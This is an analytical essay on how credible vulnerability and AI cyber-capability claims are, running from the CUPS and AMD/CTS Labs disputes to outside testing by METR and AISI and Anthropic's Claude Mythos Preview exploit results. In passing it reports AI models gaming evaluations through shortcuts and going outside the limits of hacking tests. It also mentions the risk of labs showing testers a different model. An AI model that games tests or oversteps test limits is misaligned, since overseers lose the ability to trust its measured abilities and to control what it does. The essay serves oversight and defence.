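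JFrog's *Unix CUPS Unauthenticated RCE Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports that Red Hat cut the 9.9 score, which belonged to one of the four original CVEs, to 6.1 once the details were public. Red Hat later noted that this CVE had been withdrawn because the fixes for the others covered it. JFrog rated the danger as medium. OpenPrinting (2024), the project responsible for the affected software, put the final scores between 8.4 and 9.1 and called the flaw overhyped, while thanking Margaritelli for finding it.

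In *Attacking UNIX Systems via CUPS, Part I*, Margaritelli (2024) replied that a Red Hat engineer, not he, had estimated the 9.9 score and that another had reviewed it. He said he was no expert in scoring and wouldn't have rated the impact that high himself. He defended his posts by saying that his research had taken two days, while persuading the developers to take it seriously had taken 22. "More fixes happened after two tweets than with all the arguing," he wrote. OpenPrinting says Michael Sweet, who wrote CUPS, prepared the patches between the first report and the disclosure, so it is unclear how much of that work came before the posts.

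This case is evidence that a technical tone is not enough to make a warning credible. A CVSS score is about as plain as a warning can be, and security teams read such scores every day. But this one was published without the product's name or the conditions of the attack. Much like Badlock's logo, it conveyed alarm, and nobody outside the private discussion could check it.

### What makes a report checkable

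Red Hat's notice to customers about CUPS is a good model for a single flaw. It lists the steps that must all happen before an attack succeeds, and gives one command that shows whether the service is running and two more that stop it and keep it off. Administrators could check their own machines without deciding which experts were right about whether the service was exposed by default. Margaritelli found it open to the network on his own new laptop, and hundreds of thousands of machines answered his scans of the internet. JFrog tested fresh installations, including the same version of Ubuntu, and found that they accepted only local connections.

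The main claim in a report on an AI model is about what the model can do across many products. Anthropic published a long technical document, called a system card, with Mythos Preview, but claims in a long document can still be hard to check. Readers first need to know whether the model attacked current software or an old version with known holes, whether it had the source code, whether the usual defences were on, and how much a human helped. A model that breaks into a stripped-down test program with a hint about where to look may fail against a normal, well-defended server.

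Failures matter as much as successes because readers need both to work out the success rate and the cost per exploit. Suppose a lab reports 20 working exploits. If the model attempted 25 targets, it succeeded 80% of the time, and if it attempted 2,500, it succeeded 0.8% of the time. At $50 an attempt, each exploit cost $62.50 in the first case and $6,250 in the second. Defenders need to know this cost because Jiang and colleagues' patching game suggests that the best way to rank flaws depends on how cheaply attackers can develop exploits.

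A report should also compare the model with earlier tools. Badlock began with one such tool, a fuzzer, which bombards software with malformed input. At a testing event in June 2015, a fuzzer from Codenomicon, the company that had named Heartbleed, sent Samba a strange packet. If a fuzzer or last year's model finds the same flaws in the same code for the same money, the new model adds little to the danger. OpenPrinting claimed that automated methods could never have found the CUPS flaw, but it ran no test. In a fair comparison, each tool would get the same code and budget, and the report would list what each one missed.

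The hardest requirement to meet is publishing steps that others can repeat. If the vendor has already patched a flaw, a lab can publish the affected version and a demonstration so that anyone can confirm the flaw is real. To check that the model found it alone, or for $62.50, outsiders also need the model itself, its instructions, and the tools and time it had. If the lab has withheld the model, outsiders can run the same procedure on public models and see whether the results match the lab's. Matching results would suggest that the lab's testing method is sound, but readers would still have to take the lab's word for the result that alarmed it.

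### Who reads it

Plain notices already seem to reach the administrators who install patches, contrary to the usual argument for publicity that hardly anyone reads plain technical reports. A survey cited in *Software Security Patch Management* (2020) found that 78% of respondents used security advisories as a source of information about patches and 71% used official vendor notices, compared with 39% for news and 18% for social media.

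Those people often lack context. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (2026), a review of earlier studies, finds that teams frequently don't have the information they need to rank flaws with confidence, and that developers complain of security advice that arrives too late or with too little detail to act on. That supports the case for detailed reports. But the review also found that some security specialists struggled to get developers to act on findings sent through formal ticketing systems, so even an accurate report can sit in a queue.

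The reply is stronger when it concerns people who control budgets. Red Hat admits in its account of Badlock that the hype drew top management's attention to the problem at many companies, and adds that this wouldn't be necessary if they had taken security more seriously to begin with. In *The Real Problem With Naming Vulnerabilities*, Miessler (2016) found it troubling that anyone needs marketing "to convince people to do the obvious and necessary". Both are probably right, but companies that already take security seriously need the warning least. And only executives can approve the broad changes that a capability disclosure calls for.

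One way around this is for someone inside the organisation to explain the report to non-specialists. *BadLock Vulnerability (CVE-2016-2118)* (Ullrich, 2016), published on the day of the Badlock patch, included a short section on what to tell your boss, spouse or parent, which began by saying that nothing had fundamentally changed. A security team with a good technical report can write its own version of that section, as alarming as the facts require. But a small hospital with two IT staff may have nobody with time to read the report, and its director may hear about the danger on the news or not at all.

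## The case for outside confirmation

Few defenders can check a lab's claim themselves, so supporters of outside confirmation argue that defenders should act on an alarming claim only after someone with no stake in it has tested it. Their best example dates from March 2018, when CTS Labs, an Israeli security company with six employees, announced 13 flaws in AMD's processors in a way that made many experts doubt them. The flaws were real, and AMD acknowledged them eight days after learning of them.

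### Thirteen flaws and a disclaimer

CTS Labs sent its findings to AMD on 12 March and went public less than 24 hours later, according to an AMD statement reproduced in *AMD Confirms CTS-Labs Exploits* (Cutress, 2018). Researchers normally give a manufacturer about 90 days' notice. The launch site, amdflaws.com, left out the technical details. The flaws had names such as RYZENFALL and MASTERKEY. The speakers in CTS's glossy video appeared in front of stock photos of offices and data centres, according to CyberScoop's *What's worse?*. In a disclaimer, CTS wrote that it might have "an economic interest" in the shares of the companies it reported on.

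Less than an hour after the launch, Viceroy Research, a short seller (an investor that profits when a share price falls), published what it called an "obituary" for AMD, according to SecurityWeek's *AMD Chip Flaws Confirmed by More Researchers*. Viceroy valued the company at $0.00 and predicted bankruptcy, according to Axios' *AMD chip flaw disclosure report met with industry skepticism* (2018). Its founder, Fraser Perring, told Reuters that an anonymous sender had emailed him a draft of the CTS report the afternoon before, and that Viceroy had then taken a "sizeable" short position. Viceroy denied any connection with CTS, which avoided questions about its own financial interests. Traders had sold about 15 million more AMD shares short on the Friday and Monday before the launch, according to the Reuters story, which ran as Computerworld's *Security firm says it has found AMD chip flaws* (2018).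 AMD's stock still closed up 1% on launch day.

Many experts dismissed the findings along with the people who presented them. Firmware Security (2018), a blog that collected first reactions, quoted one researcher who called the paper garbage and its writers "PR seeking clowns". Dark Reading's *AMD Processor Flaws Real, But Limited* recounts that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, mocked the idea that replacing a computer's basic firmware with a malicious version counted as a security problem. He had a point, because an attacker needed administrator rights on the machine to use any of the 13 flaws. But security researcher Matthew Garrett warned on the first day that people would dismiss the flaws for this reason and would be wrong to. An attacker who already controlled a computer could use them to hide malware in the processor's security chip, where it would survive reinstalling the operating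 system.

CTS's chief financial officer, Yaron Luk-Zilberman, defended the company's haste in *Our Interesting Call with CTS-Labs* (Cutress, 2018). He said that AMD might need as long as a year to fix the flaws and that customers deserved to know what they were buying in the meantime. AMD soon promised fixes within weeks. When Cutress asked why the flaws had no CVE numbers, CTS's chief executive, Ido Li On, replied that "this really is our first rodeo".

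### What the review restored

Before the launch, CTS paid Trail of Bits, a New York security company, $16,000 for an outside review, and one analyst spent a week on it. CTS supplied working attack code and step-by-step instructions for each flaw. Li On said that Trail of Bits reproduced every result without talking to CTS.

Dan Guido, the chief executive of Trail of Bits, vouched for the flaws on Twitter on launch day. Two days later, in *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018), his company confirmed that the code had worked on the hardware it tested. It also listed what an attacker would need, judged that most users faced no immediate risk, and said it had advised CTS to disclose through a coordination centre such as CERT/CC. Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, wrote that the affair would have been hard to take seriously without this review.

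Check Point, a security company that had no relationship with CTS and took no payment, also verified two of the flaws on 19 March and called the disclosure "very irresponsible". Alex Ionescu, a Windows security expert, confirmed the findings too. On 20 March AMD acknowledged all the issues and referred readers to the Trail of Bits post for an explanation of how hard the attacks would be.

The launch had led people to doubt that the flaws existed and that CTS-Labs was describing their severity fairly. The review restored confidence within a week that the flaws were real. It moved opinion on their severity towards the sceptics, because Trail of Bits thought most attackers could not carry out the attacks. Nobody outside CTS-Labs and AMD settled how long the fixes would take. CTS-Labs answered AMD's statement by predicting that several would take months, and noted that AMD had given no date for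 the family of flaws called CHIMERA. Trail of Bits had expressly left impact and patches for AMD to judge, and AMD had an obvious interest in the answer.

The review did not repair CTS's reputation either. Schneier (2018), a well-known security writer, titled his post *Israeli Security Company Attacks AMD by Publishing Zero-Day Exploits* and later added AMD's confirmation at the end. Trail of Bits noticed that most of the public discussion was about how the flaws were disclosed rather than the flaws themselves. The week of doubt probably did administrators little harm, since AMD had no fix for them to install yet. It would have done more harm if attackers had already been using the flaws.

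### How much a check is worth

The defender described earlier had 50% confidence in a lab's claim, which rose only to about 56% after the announcement because the lab would probably have announced it even if it were false. If a tester who confirms 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones confirms this one, the defender's confidence rises from 56% to about 92%. Confirmation from a business partner who endorses 95% of true claims and 80% of false ones would instead raise it from 56% to only about 60%, because the partner endorses most false claims too.

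A tester can reliably reject false claims only if it has nothing to gain by agreeing with them, knows how to run the test, has enough access to the model, and finishes before defenders must decide. AI labs make these conditions harder to meet than they were for AMD's processors.

Independence is difficult partly because somebody has to pay for the testing. OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers payment to all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the result. Trail of Bits shows that a paid review can still be credible if the reviewer discloses the fee and publishes conclusions the client dislikes. But a tester that hopes for another contract may still soften its wording. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their systems, takes no money from AI companies,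 but it needs access to their models and uses large amounts of it for free. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed back when they asked for redactions.

Competent testers can also be wrong. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which models attacked simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes, improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the top budget. A tester who stopped at 10 million might have told defenders that a warning was exaggerated. Testers can overestimate a model's abilities too. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours,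 then cut the estimate to about 6 hours after finding that the model had passed some tests by exploiting shortcuts.

The analogy with AMD is weakest on access, because anyone could buy an AMD processor but a lab can refuse to share a model. In August 2026, after OpenAI models went outside the intended limits of hacking tests at AISI and the testing company Irregular, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of how it handles outside testing. The following month, Kelly (2026) relayed reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would give AISI its new models to test. It was Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

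Labs can meet the remaining objection, that confirmation comes too late, by arranging the check before they announce anything, as CTS did. Even so, a defender who always waits for confirmation will sometimes wait too long. Suppose a precaution costs $50,000 and would prevent a $500,000 loss if the claim is true. It pays off whenever the claim is more than 10% likely, so the lab's announcement, at 56%, is reason enough to act. A $350,000 precaution against the same loss pays off only above 70%, so the defender is better off waiting for the tester. Acting only on confirmed claims is therefore too strict a rule for cheap measures and most useful for expensive ones, such as rebuilding a network or doubling a security team.

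### Whose word is worth most

A lab's commercial partners are the least credible source of outside confirmation. They may know the model well, but the lab chose them, and they have a business reason to stay on good terms with it. The companies that endorsed Mythos Preview when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its programme of early access for defenders, were in this position. Their praise has some value, since endorsing a poor model would embarrass a large company, but defenders should expect to hear it whether the lab's claim is accurate or somewhat inflated.

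Paid contractors rank a step higher in credibility because their business depends on their reputation with many clients. Irregular tested GPT-5 for OpenAI and published its assessment after OpenAI reviewed the text for confidentiality and accuracy. Trail of Bits had more freedom and used it to disagree publicly with CTS.

Government institutes don't depend on the lab for income, and they can test several companies' models in the same way. A good recent example is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. On 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's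 JavaScript engine, it never produced an exploit that could run the attacker's own code, while the strongest models did so for 20 of them on average. The institutes also reported that the model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting attacks, and that their simulated network lacked the active defenders a real one might have. A security team can use findings like these because they neither dismiss nor exaggerate the threat.

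A government has its own interests, though, including in how a Chinese model compares with American ones, and its testers can stop publishing. AISI published its results for Mythos Preview in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. CAISI's access to models has grown, but its position is worse. It signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models with reduced safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. By November it had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

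The White House has kept its newer testing scheme just as private. In August it finalised voluntary tests of hacking ability, but an official gave no details of how the government would report the results, according to Rozen (2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still secret more than a month later, CBS News reported (2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The administration then declined to give key documents about it to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Such tests may help officials, but they don't help a hospital's IT staff who never see the results.

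On the narrower question of whether a flaw is real, the maintainer of the affected software is more credible than any institute, because confirming the flaw means admitting a fault in its own product. That is why AMD's statement ended the argument over whether the reported flaws existed. In early 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did the same for Anthropic by issuing 22 CVEs for flaws that the model Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. But a maintainer sees only the flaws reported to it, so Mozilla could confirm those 22 but had no way to know what the search had cost or how the model would do on other software.

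Open replication deserves the most trust, since defenders don't have to rely on any single tester. The Kimi K3 assessment used a public test of browser flaws, and Moonshot planned to release the model's weights, the files needed to run it. Other researchers could then repeat the measurement. For Mythos Preview, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) could only compile the public evidence. However, full replication becomes possible only once a model is widely available, and by then attackers can run it too.

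### What labs let testers publish

Contracts between labs and testers determine how much of the testers' findings defenders get to read. In July 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys labs about safety, that outsiders who tested a released model on their own could publish freely. It said that results from pre-release tests fell under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI had the final say over what went into its system cards. Contract excerpts OpenAI published that November are consistent with this. They require testers to get written approval before publishing and treat everything an unreleased model produces as confidential. If a lab with these terms withholds a model, its testers need the lab's permission to publish anything about it.

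A favourable verdict can keep its full value even if the lab could have vetoed its publication. If a lab hires one tester of the quality described earlier and the tester confirms the claim, the defender's estimate still reaches 92%. But if the lab can hire five testers whose mistakes are independent and publish whichever verdict it likes, a false claim would win at least one confirmation about 41% of the time, and a single published confirmation would raise the estimate to only about 75%. A defender should therefore want to know how many testers the lab hired, as well as the published verdict.

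METR has negotiated better terms. Its pilot in February and March 2026 covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and none of these companies had a right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy. They could still redact non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company did so.

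METR's work on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a useful model for confirming a single lab's claims. The section METR reviewed was about AI that automates research, not hacking, but the same arrangement would suit a claim about exploits. METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that the company had removed from the public version, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tried to mark each conclusion that rested on evidence the public couldn't see. METR (2026) published both the original and the updated review, with an appendix on the differences.

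### Proposals for independent audits

Testing one model at a time lets the lab choose which claims get checked. Several proposals would have outsiders examine the company instead. The most detailed is *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief, and 47 co-authors. It defines four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1, the lowest, is an audit over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. Brundage launched a nonprofit called AVERI to promote this kind of auditing. According to Fortune (2026), Level 1 resembles the limited-access outside testing that labs already accept. Fortune adds that some people read the European Union's AI rules as implying a need for independent auditors.

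In a conversation published by the legal site Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. A lab could cheat similarly by giving testers a different model from the one it uses. For defenders, the greater benefit of audits is speed. If auditors had already examined how a lab runs its hacking tests and counts its failures, defenders would have some reason to believe an announcement immediately, before anyone had repeated the work. An audit would not show that a particular result was right, so expensive decisions would still need a separate test.

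Funding is as hard a problem for auditors as for testers. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, lists confirming safety claims as one purpose of outside assessment. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the labs pay into a common fund so that no lab paid its own assessor directly. The Forum would convene the founding members and supply the first money. The Decoder reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million goal when it launched, and that its donors included employees of leading AI companies. Brundage presented those gifts as a sign that insiders want more accountability. METR won't accept donations from employees of frontier labs.

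## How Claude Mythos Preview was announced and received

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 with a prominent announcement, a technical report and endorsements from other companies. Each was meant for different readers, so what defenders believed about the model depended a good deal on which one they read.

Some people had heard of Claude Mythos Preview before its launch. About two weeks earlier, a misconfigured publishing system had exposed a draft blog post in which Anthropic called the model "a step change" and predicted a wave of models that would outpace defenders, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Until the launch, the public had only Anthropic's own description of the unreleased model.

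### The launch documents

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) was the page for executives, officials and reporters. It introduced a programme in which eleven organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products and in open-source software. More than 40 others would also get access. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. It gave three examples that the software's maintainers had since fixed, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg. Experts could look up those patches, but the page gave readers no way to check the thousands of other vulnerabilities. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

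Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* for practitioners. They work with Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities. The paper includes some of the costs and failures that a sceptical reader needs. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but they warned that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. After several thousand scans of Linux, the model had produced no working attack from outside the machine, though it had written several for someone who already had an account.

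Security professionals could check a named flaw such as CVE-2026-4747, a 17-year-old hole in the FreeBSD operating system. They could not check most of the post, because over 99% of the flaws still had no patch and Anthropic would not describe them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some claims "difficult to verify", and published hash commitments, short codes that can later prove the secret reports already existed. Their advice to defenders required less trust, because shortening patch cycles, turning on automatic updates and searching one's own code with models already on sale would make sense even if Mythos Preview were weaker than they said.

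The longest document was Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which is about 245 pages long and covers topics from the model's alignment to its possible welfare. Its seven pages on hacking contain the most sober account of the model in the launch material. Outside testers, whom Anthropic did not name, found that the model could attack a small, weakly secured company network from start to finish. It failed in a simulation of industrial equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, an enclosure that limits what a program can reach.

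The partners' statements were the hardest part of the announcement to check. Igor Tsyganskiy, Microsoft's chief information security officer, wrote about the opportunity to use AI responsibly, and Cisco's Anthony Grieco said there was "no going back". In flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile close reading of the launch, the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer pointed out that no partner had confirmed a specific finding. The partners had a good reason not to describe unpatched flaws in their own products, but a company that had used the model for weeks could have given a count of confirmed flaws or compared the model with its existing tools.

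Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's red team, told Axios that the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*). He expected other companies to match it within six to 18 months. The number grew as the audience became less technical. Anthropic gave no total in the system card's security pages, wrote "thousands" in its two web posts, and said "tens of thousands" in an interview. The statements may all be accurate, since Graham was describing what the model could find and the posts counted only serious flaws already found, but a reader of the headlines would have had trouble telling these claims apart.

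### Where the thousands came from

The model rated the severity of the flaws it found. Contractors had checked 198 of its reports by hand, agreeing exactly with the rating in 89% of cases and coming within one level in 98%. The headline number was a projection by Carlini and colleagues, who wrote that if this pattern held, they would have over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones.

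Tom's Hardware, as flyingpenguin quotes it, called the launch a sales pitch because the claim relied on "just 198 manual reviews". How the reports were selected is a bigger problem than how many were reviewed. Carlini and colleagues explained that they sent the highest-severity bugs to the reviewers, so the sample may well contain the clearest cases, and the other reports could be worse. If Anthropic had picked 198 reports at random, the true rate of agreement would probably lie within about four percentage points of 89%.

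The 198 reports had also passed the company's filtering, so they can't show how many false alarms the model raised. Bruce Schneier and David Lie made this objection in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), calling the published examples a "highlight reel". If a model raises thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort through them, so the missing false-alarm rate matters to any team that wants to know what an attacker could do with the model.

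Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made the same complaint in the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, and added that Anthropic had offered no comparison with existing automated tools. Both points are partly right. For memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space it should use, a standard tool confirms whether a crash is real, and Carlini and colleagues had yet to see a false positive in FFmpeg. They conceded that they had no such check for logic errors, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in. They also noted that years of automated testing, known as fuzzing, had missed the FFmpeg flaw, but they didn't run a fuzzer and the model on the same code with the same budget.

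### 181 exploits against two

One comparison seemed to support Anthropic's case without these complications. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous flagship model, had produced working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages, twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in the new test.

According to the system card, Anthropic tested the model on the JavaScript engine from Firefox 147, which ran in a container with a harness imitating the browser process that handles a web page. Anthropic left out layers of the browser's defence, including the sandbox, which is meant to confine an attacker who has taken over that process. It also supplied the flaws, which were 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had found and Mozilla had fixed in Firefox 148. The model had five attempts at each category, 250 in all, and its instructions named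 the category to start from. To earn full marks, it had to read a secret and copy it to another directory, which JavaScript alone can't do.

Mythos Preview earned full marks in 181 attempts, or 72.4%, and gained partial control in 29 more. Almost every success used the same two bugs, whichever crash the attempt had started from. Anthropic then repeated the test without those two bugs, and the rate of full marks fell to 4.4%. Ottenheimer based much of his criticism on that figure, which appears in a chart in the system card. Over the whole exercise, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably.

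Mythos Preview gained control in 72% of attempts when it was given flaws that an older model had found, in a browser engine without its usual protections. Nearly all of the successes used the same two bugs. This is still a large improvement over Opus 4.6 at finishing an exploit, but it doesn't demonstrate an attack on Firefox users, because a real attacker would still have to escape the sandbox.

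Careful writers left out these conditions when they repeated the results. Schneier and Lie, who were criticising Anthropic for giving too little information, wrote that the model had made "181 usable attacks". *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to a summary in which Rob Wiblin said Mythos Preview could turn a Firefox bug into a way "to accomplish something really bad" 72% of the time.

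Anthropic's presentation made this mistake easy. In the technical post, Carlini and colleagues mentioned the missing sandbox only in a footnote. Much further down, they wrote in parentheses that all the exploits in the post worked on fully hardened systems with every defence enabled. That remark is in a part about newly discovered flaws and may apply only to them, but a reader who had skipped the footnote would reasonably take it to include Firefox. They also reported a more alarming result, a browser exploit that escaped the sandbox by combining four vulnerabilities. Nobody outside Anthropic could check this claim because the vulnerabilities had not yet been patched.

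Ottenheimer's reading also has problems. He argued that without the two best bugs, Mythos Preview was indistinguishable from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview outperformed its predecessors even without those bugs, although its 4.4% success rate makes the margin less certain. He also mocked the 250 attempts as trivial next to a fuzzer's output, but a fuzzer only finds crashes, and in this test the model was given crashes and had to develop exploits from them.

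More importantly, an attacker with many crashes needs only one that works, and has no reason to leave out the easiest bugs. The 72% is therefore closer to the risk for software that still contains bugs like those two, while the 4.4% is a better guide for software whose defenders have already removed them. Most software has had less scrutiny than Firefox, so the higher figure may be more relevant to many organisations, as far as either applies outside the test.

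Another test in the same post supports Anthropic's claim better, though it's harder to summarize in a headline. The red team ran its models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash from one to five. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached level three once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. Ten in 7,000 is a low rate, but the test had a clear denominator and the model had to find the flaws itself. Anthropic later tried the model on 18 recent Firefox security patches, and it built working exploits for eight of them without help. That makes it unlikely that the original result was just luck with two particular bugs.

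### Did holding the model back prove anything?

The strongest evidence of sincerity Anthropic could offer was its decision to forgo selling the model, which Schneier and Lie called "evidence of seriousness". The Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published framework for handling dangerous models, did not require this decision, according to a footnote in the system card. Because the decision was voluntary, it is better evidence of what Anthropic believes than compliance with a rule would have been, but outsiders have no published threshold to check it against.

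It is less clear how much Anthropic gave up by limiting the release. Graham told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, reported that the investor Marc Andreessen questioned whether security was the real reason for the limits or whether Anthropic lacked the computing power for a full release. The company had been suffering frequent outages and limiting customers' use at peak times. Scarcity also made the model more desirable. The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells*, an AFP report, noted that awe of its technology was good for Anthropic's business and would help if it sold shares to the public, as expected.

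Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits to the organisations in the programme, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Ottenheimer dismissed the credits as "monopoly money", because only the donations were cash and the credits paid partners to use the product Anthropic wanted them to endorse. The $100 million figure depends on the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview, so doubling that price would have doubled the stated value of the same amount of computing. The price is $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times that of Opus 4.6.

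But the criticisms about computing power and free credits are hard to reconcile. If Anthropic was short of computing power, the credits were expensive, because partners used capacity it could have sold to others. If it had capacity to spare, the credits were cheap, but it was turning away customers it could have served. Either way it gave up revenue, and nobody outside the company can work out whether the publicity was worth more.

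Giving the model to the partners was probably more convincing than withholding it from everyone else. Google competes with Anthropic in AI, and Microsoft and CrowdStrike employ some of the people best qualified to spot exaggerated claims. A company with an ordinary model would have been rash to let them use it on their own code for weeks. But this evidence doesn't help other defenders much unless the partners publish what they find.

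Withholding the model also removed the best way to check the claim. Khlaaf said that it served Anthropic's safety-first image while it "simply obscures experts' abilities" to validate the company's claims, and that Anthropic could have allowed a limited release for independent evaluation. Anthropic did give the model to some outside testers, including government organisations, but it chose them itself. Withholding the model was a costly signal, which is most useful to people who can't see the evidence, but it also hid the evidence.

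Anthropic gave up public sales of Mythos for only about two months before it began selling the model with added guardrails. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, summarized this as "scare, hype, release" and noted that the company's valuation had risen in the meantime. The release was consistent with the launch page, where Anthropic had said it hoped to sell models of this class widely once it had better safeguards. But defenders who weren't partners had a head start of only about two months, which is at the shorter end of what many of them would need to change how they patch.

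### First reactions

Few of the experts who commented in the first weeks denied that AI would make hacking easier. They disagreed about how much this model had changed and whether Anthropic was exploiting the danger. Some thought that the model was important and that Anthropic was doing so. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that Project Glasswing was "a big deal, and really necessary", and estimated that defenders had about six months before freely downloadable models caught up at finding bugs. The same week, AFP quoted him ridiculing Anthropic's "marketing schtick" of presenting a supposedly terrifying product with cute cartoons. Together, his comments suggest that defenders should discount the marketing but start work anyway.

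Platformer's author sought outside opinions partly because his fiancé works at Anthropic, which he disclosed at the top of the column. Others had interests that were easier to miss. Stamos is chief product officer of Corridor, a security start-up. AFP quoted alarming forecasts from staff at CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell protection against attacks and were both Glasswing partners. These interests are a reason to discount the views somewhat, but they alone don't make the forecasts wrong, because a security company gains from alarm whether or not it is justified.

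Schneier's opinion was similar to Stamos's, but he offered less praise. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Schneier (2026) called the launch "very much a PR play" that reporters had repeated uncritically. He also wrote that the new models could write effective exploits without human help, and that the people panicking were right about the problem, though not necessarily about its timing. He had grown less patient by June, when Anthropic had published an update on the programme. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected that almost none of the reported flaws had patches and that a company asking people to trust it without details was "a big problem".

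Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, also became more critical, and faster. In his first response, *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he guessed that the danger was smaller than claimed but credited the company with "admirable restraint". He then wrote *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, arguing that the Firefox test had run without sandboxing, that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting, and that the model was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote. The missing sandbox seems to have hurt Anthropic's credibility with Marcus more than it would have if the company had mentioned it beside the Firefox result.

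Scepticism also spread through repetition. *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, a post by the writer Cal Newport, presented two separate findings that small, cheap models could match Mythos Preview. A reader pointed out in the comments that both came from one experiment by the security company Aisle, which had shown the small models the vulnerable code directly, often with hints. Newport also judged the improvement modest because the model's score on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws from a description, had risen from about 67% to 83%. But CyberGym doesn't measure the ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, which was what worried Anthropic most, as *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained in May.

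David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that finding vulnerabilities had never been the problem: "We actually have a pile of them that we just don’t fix." He added that Mythos did little about attackers who impersonate a colleague to get into a system. He's right that more discoveries don't help a team that can't install the patches it already has. But the backlog has been tolerable largely because attackers exploit only about one flaw in a hundred. The launch documents warned that exploits were becoming cheap, and if that's true, the backlog becomes more dangerous even if nobody finds another flaw.

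Zach Lewis, who runs IT and security at the University of Health Sciences and Pharmacy in St. Louis, was more worried, because he thought people with no coding background could now launch attacks. He wanted organisations to patch the flaws they know about and restrict what employees' accounts can do. He and Lindner disagreed about how important the announcement was, but both emphasised the existing backlog of unpatched flaws.

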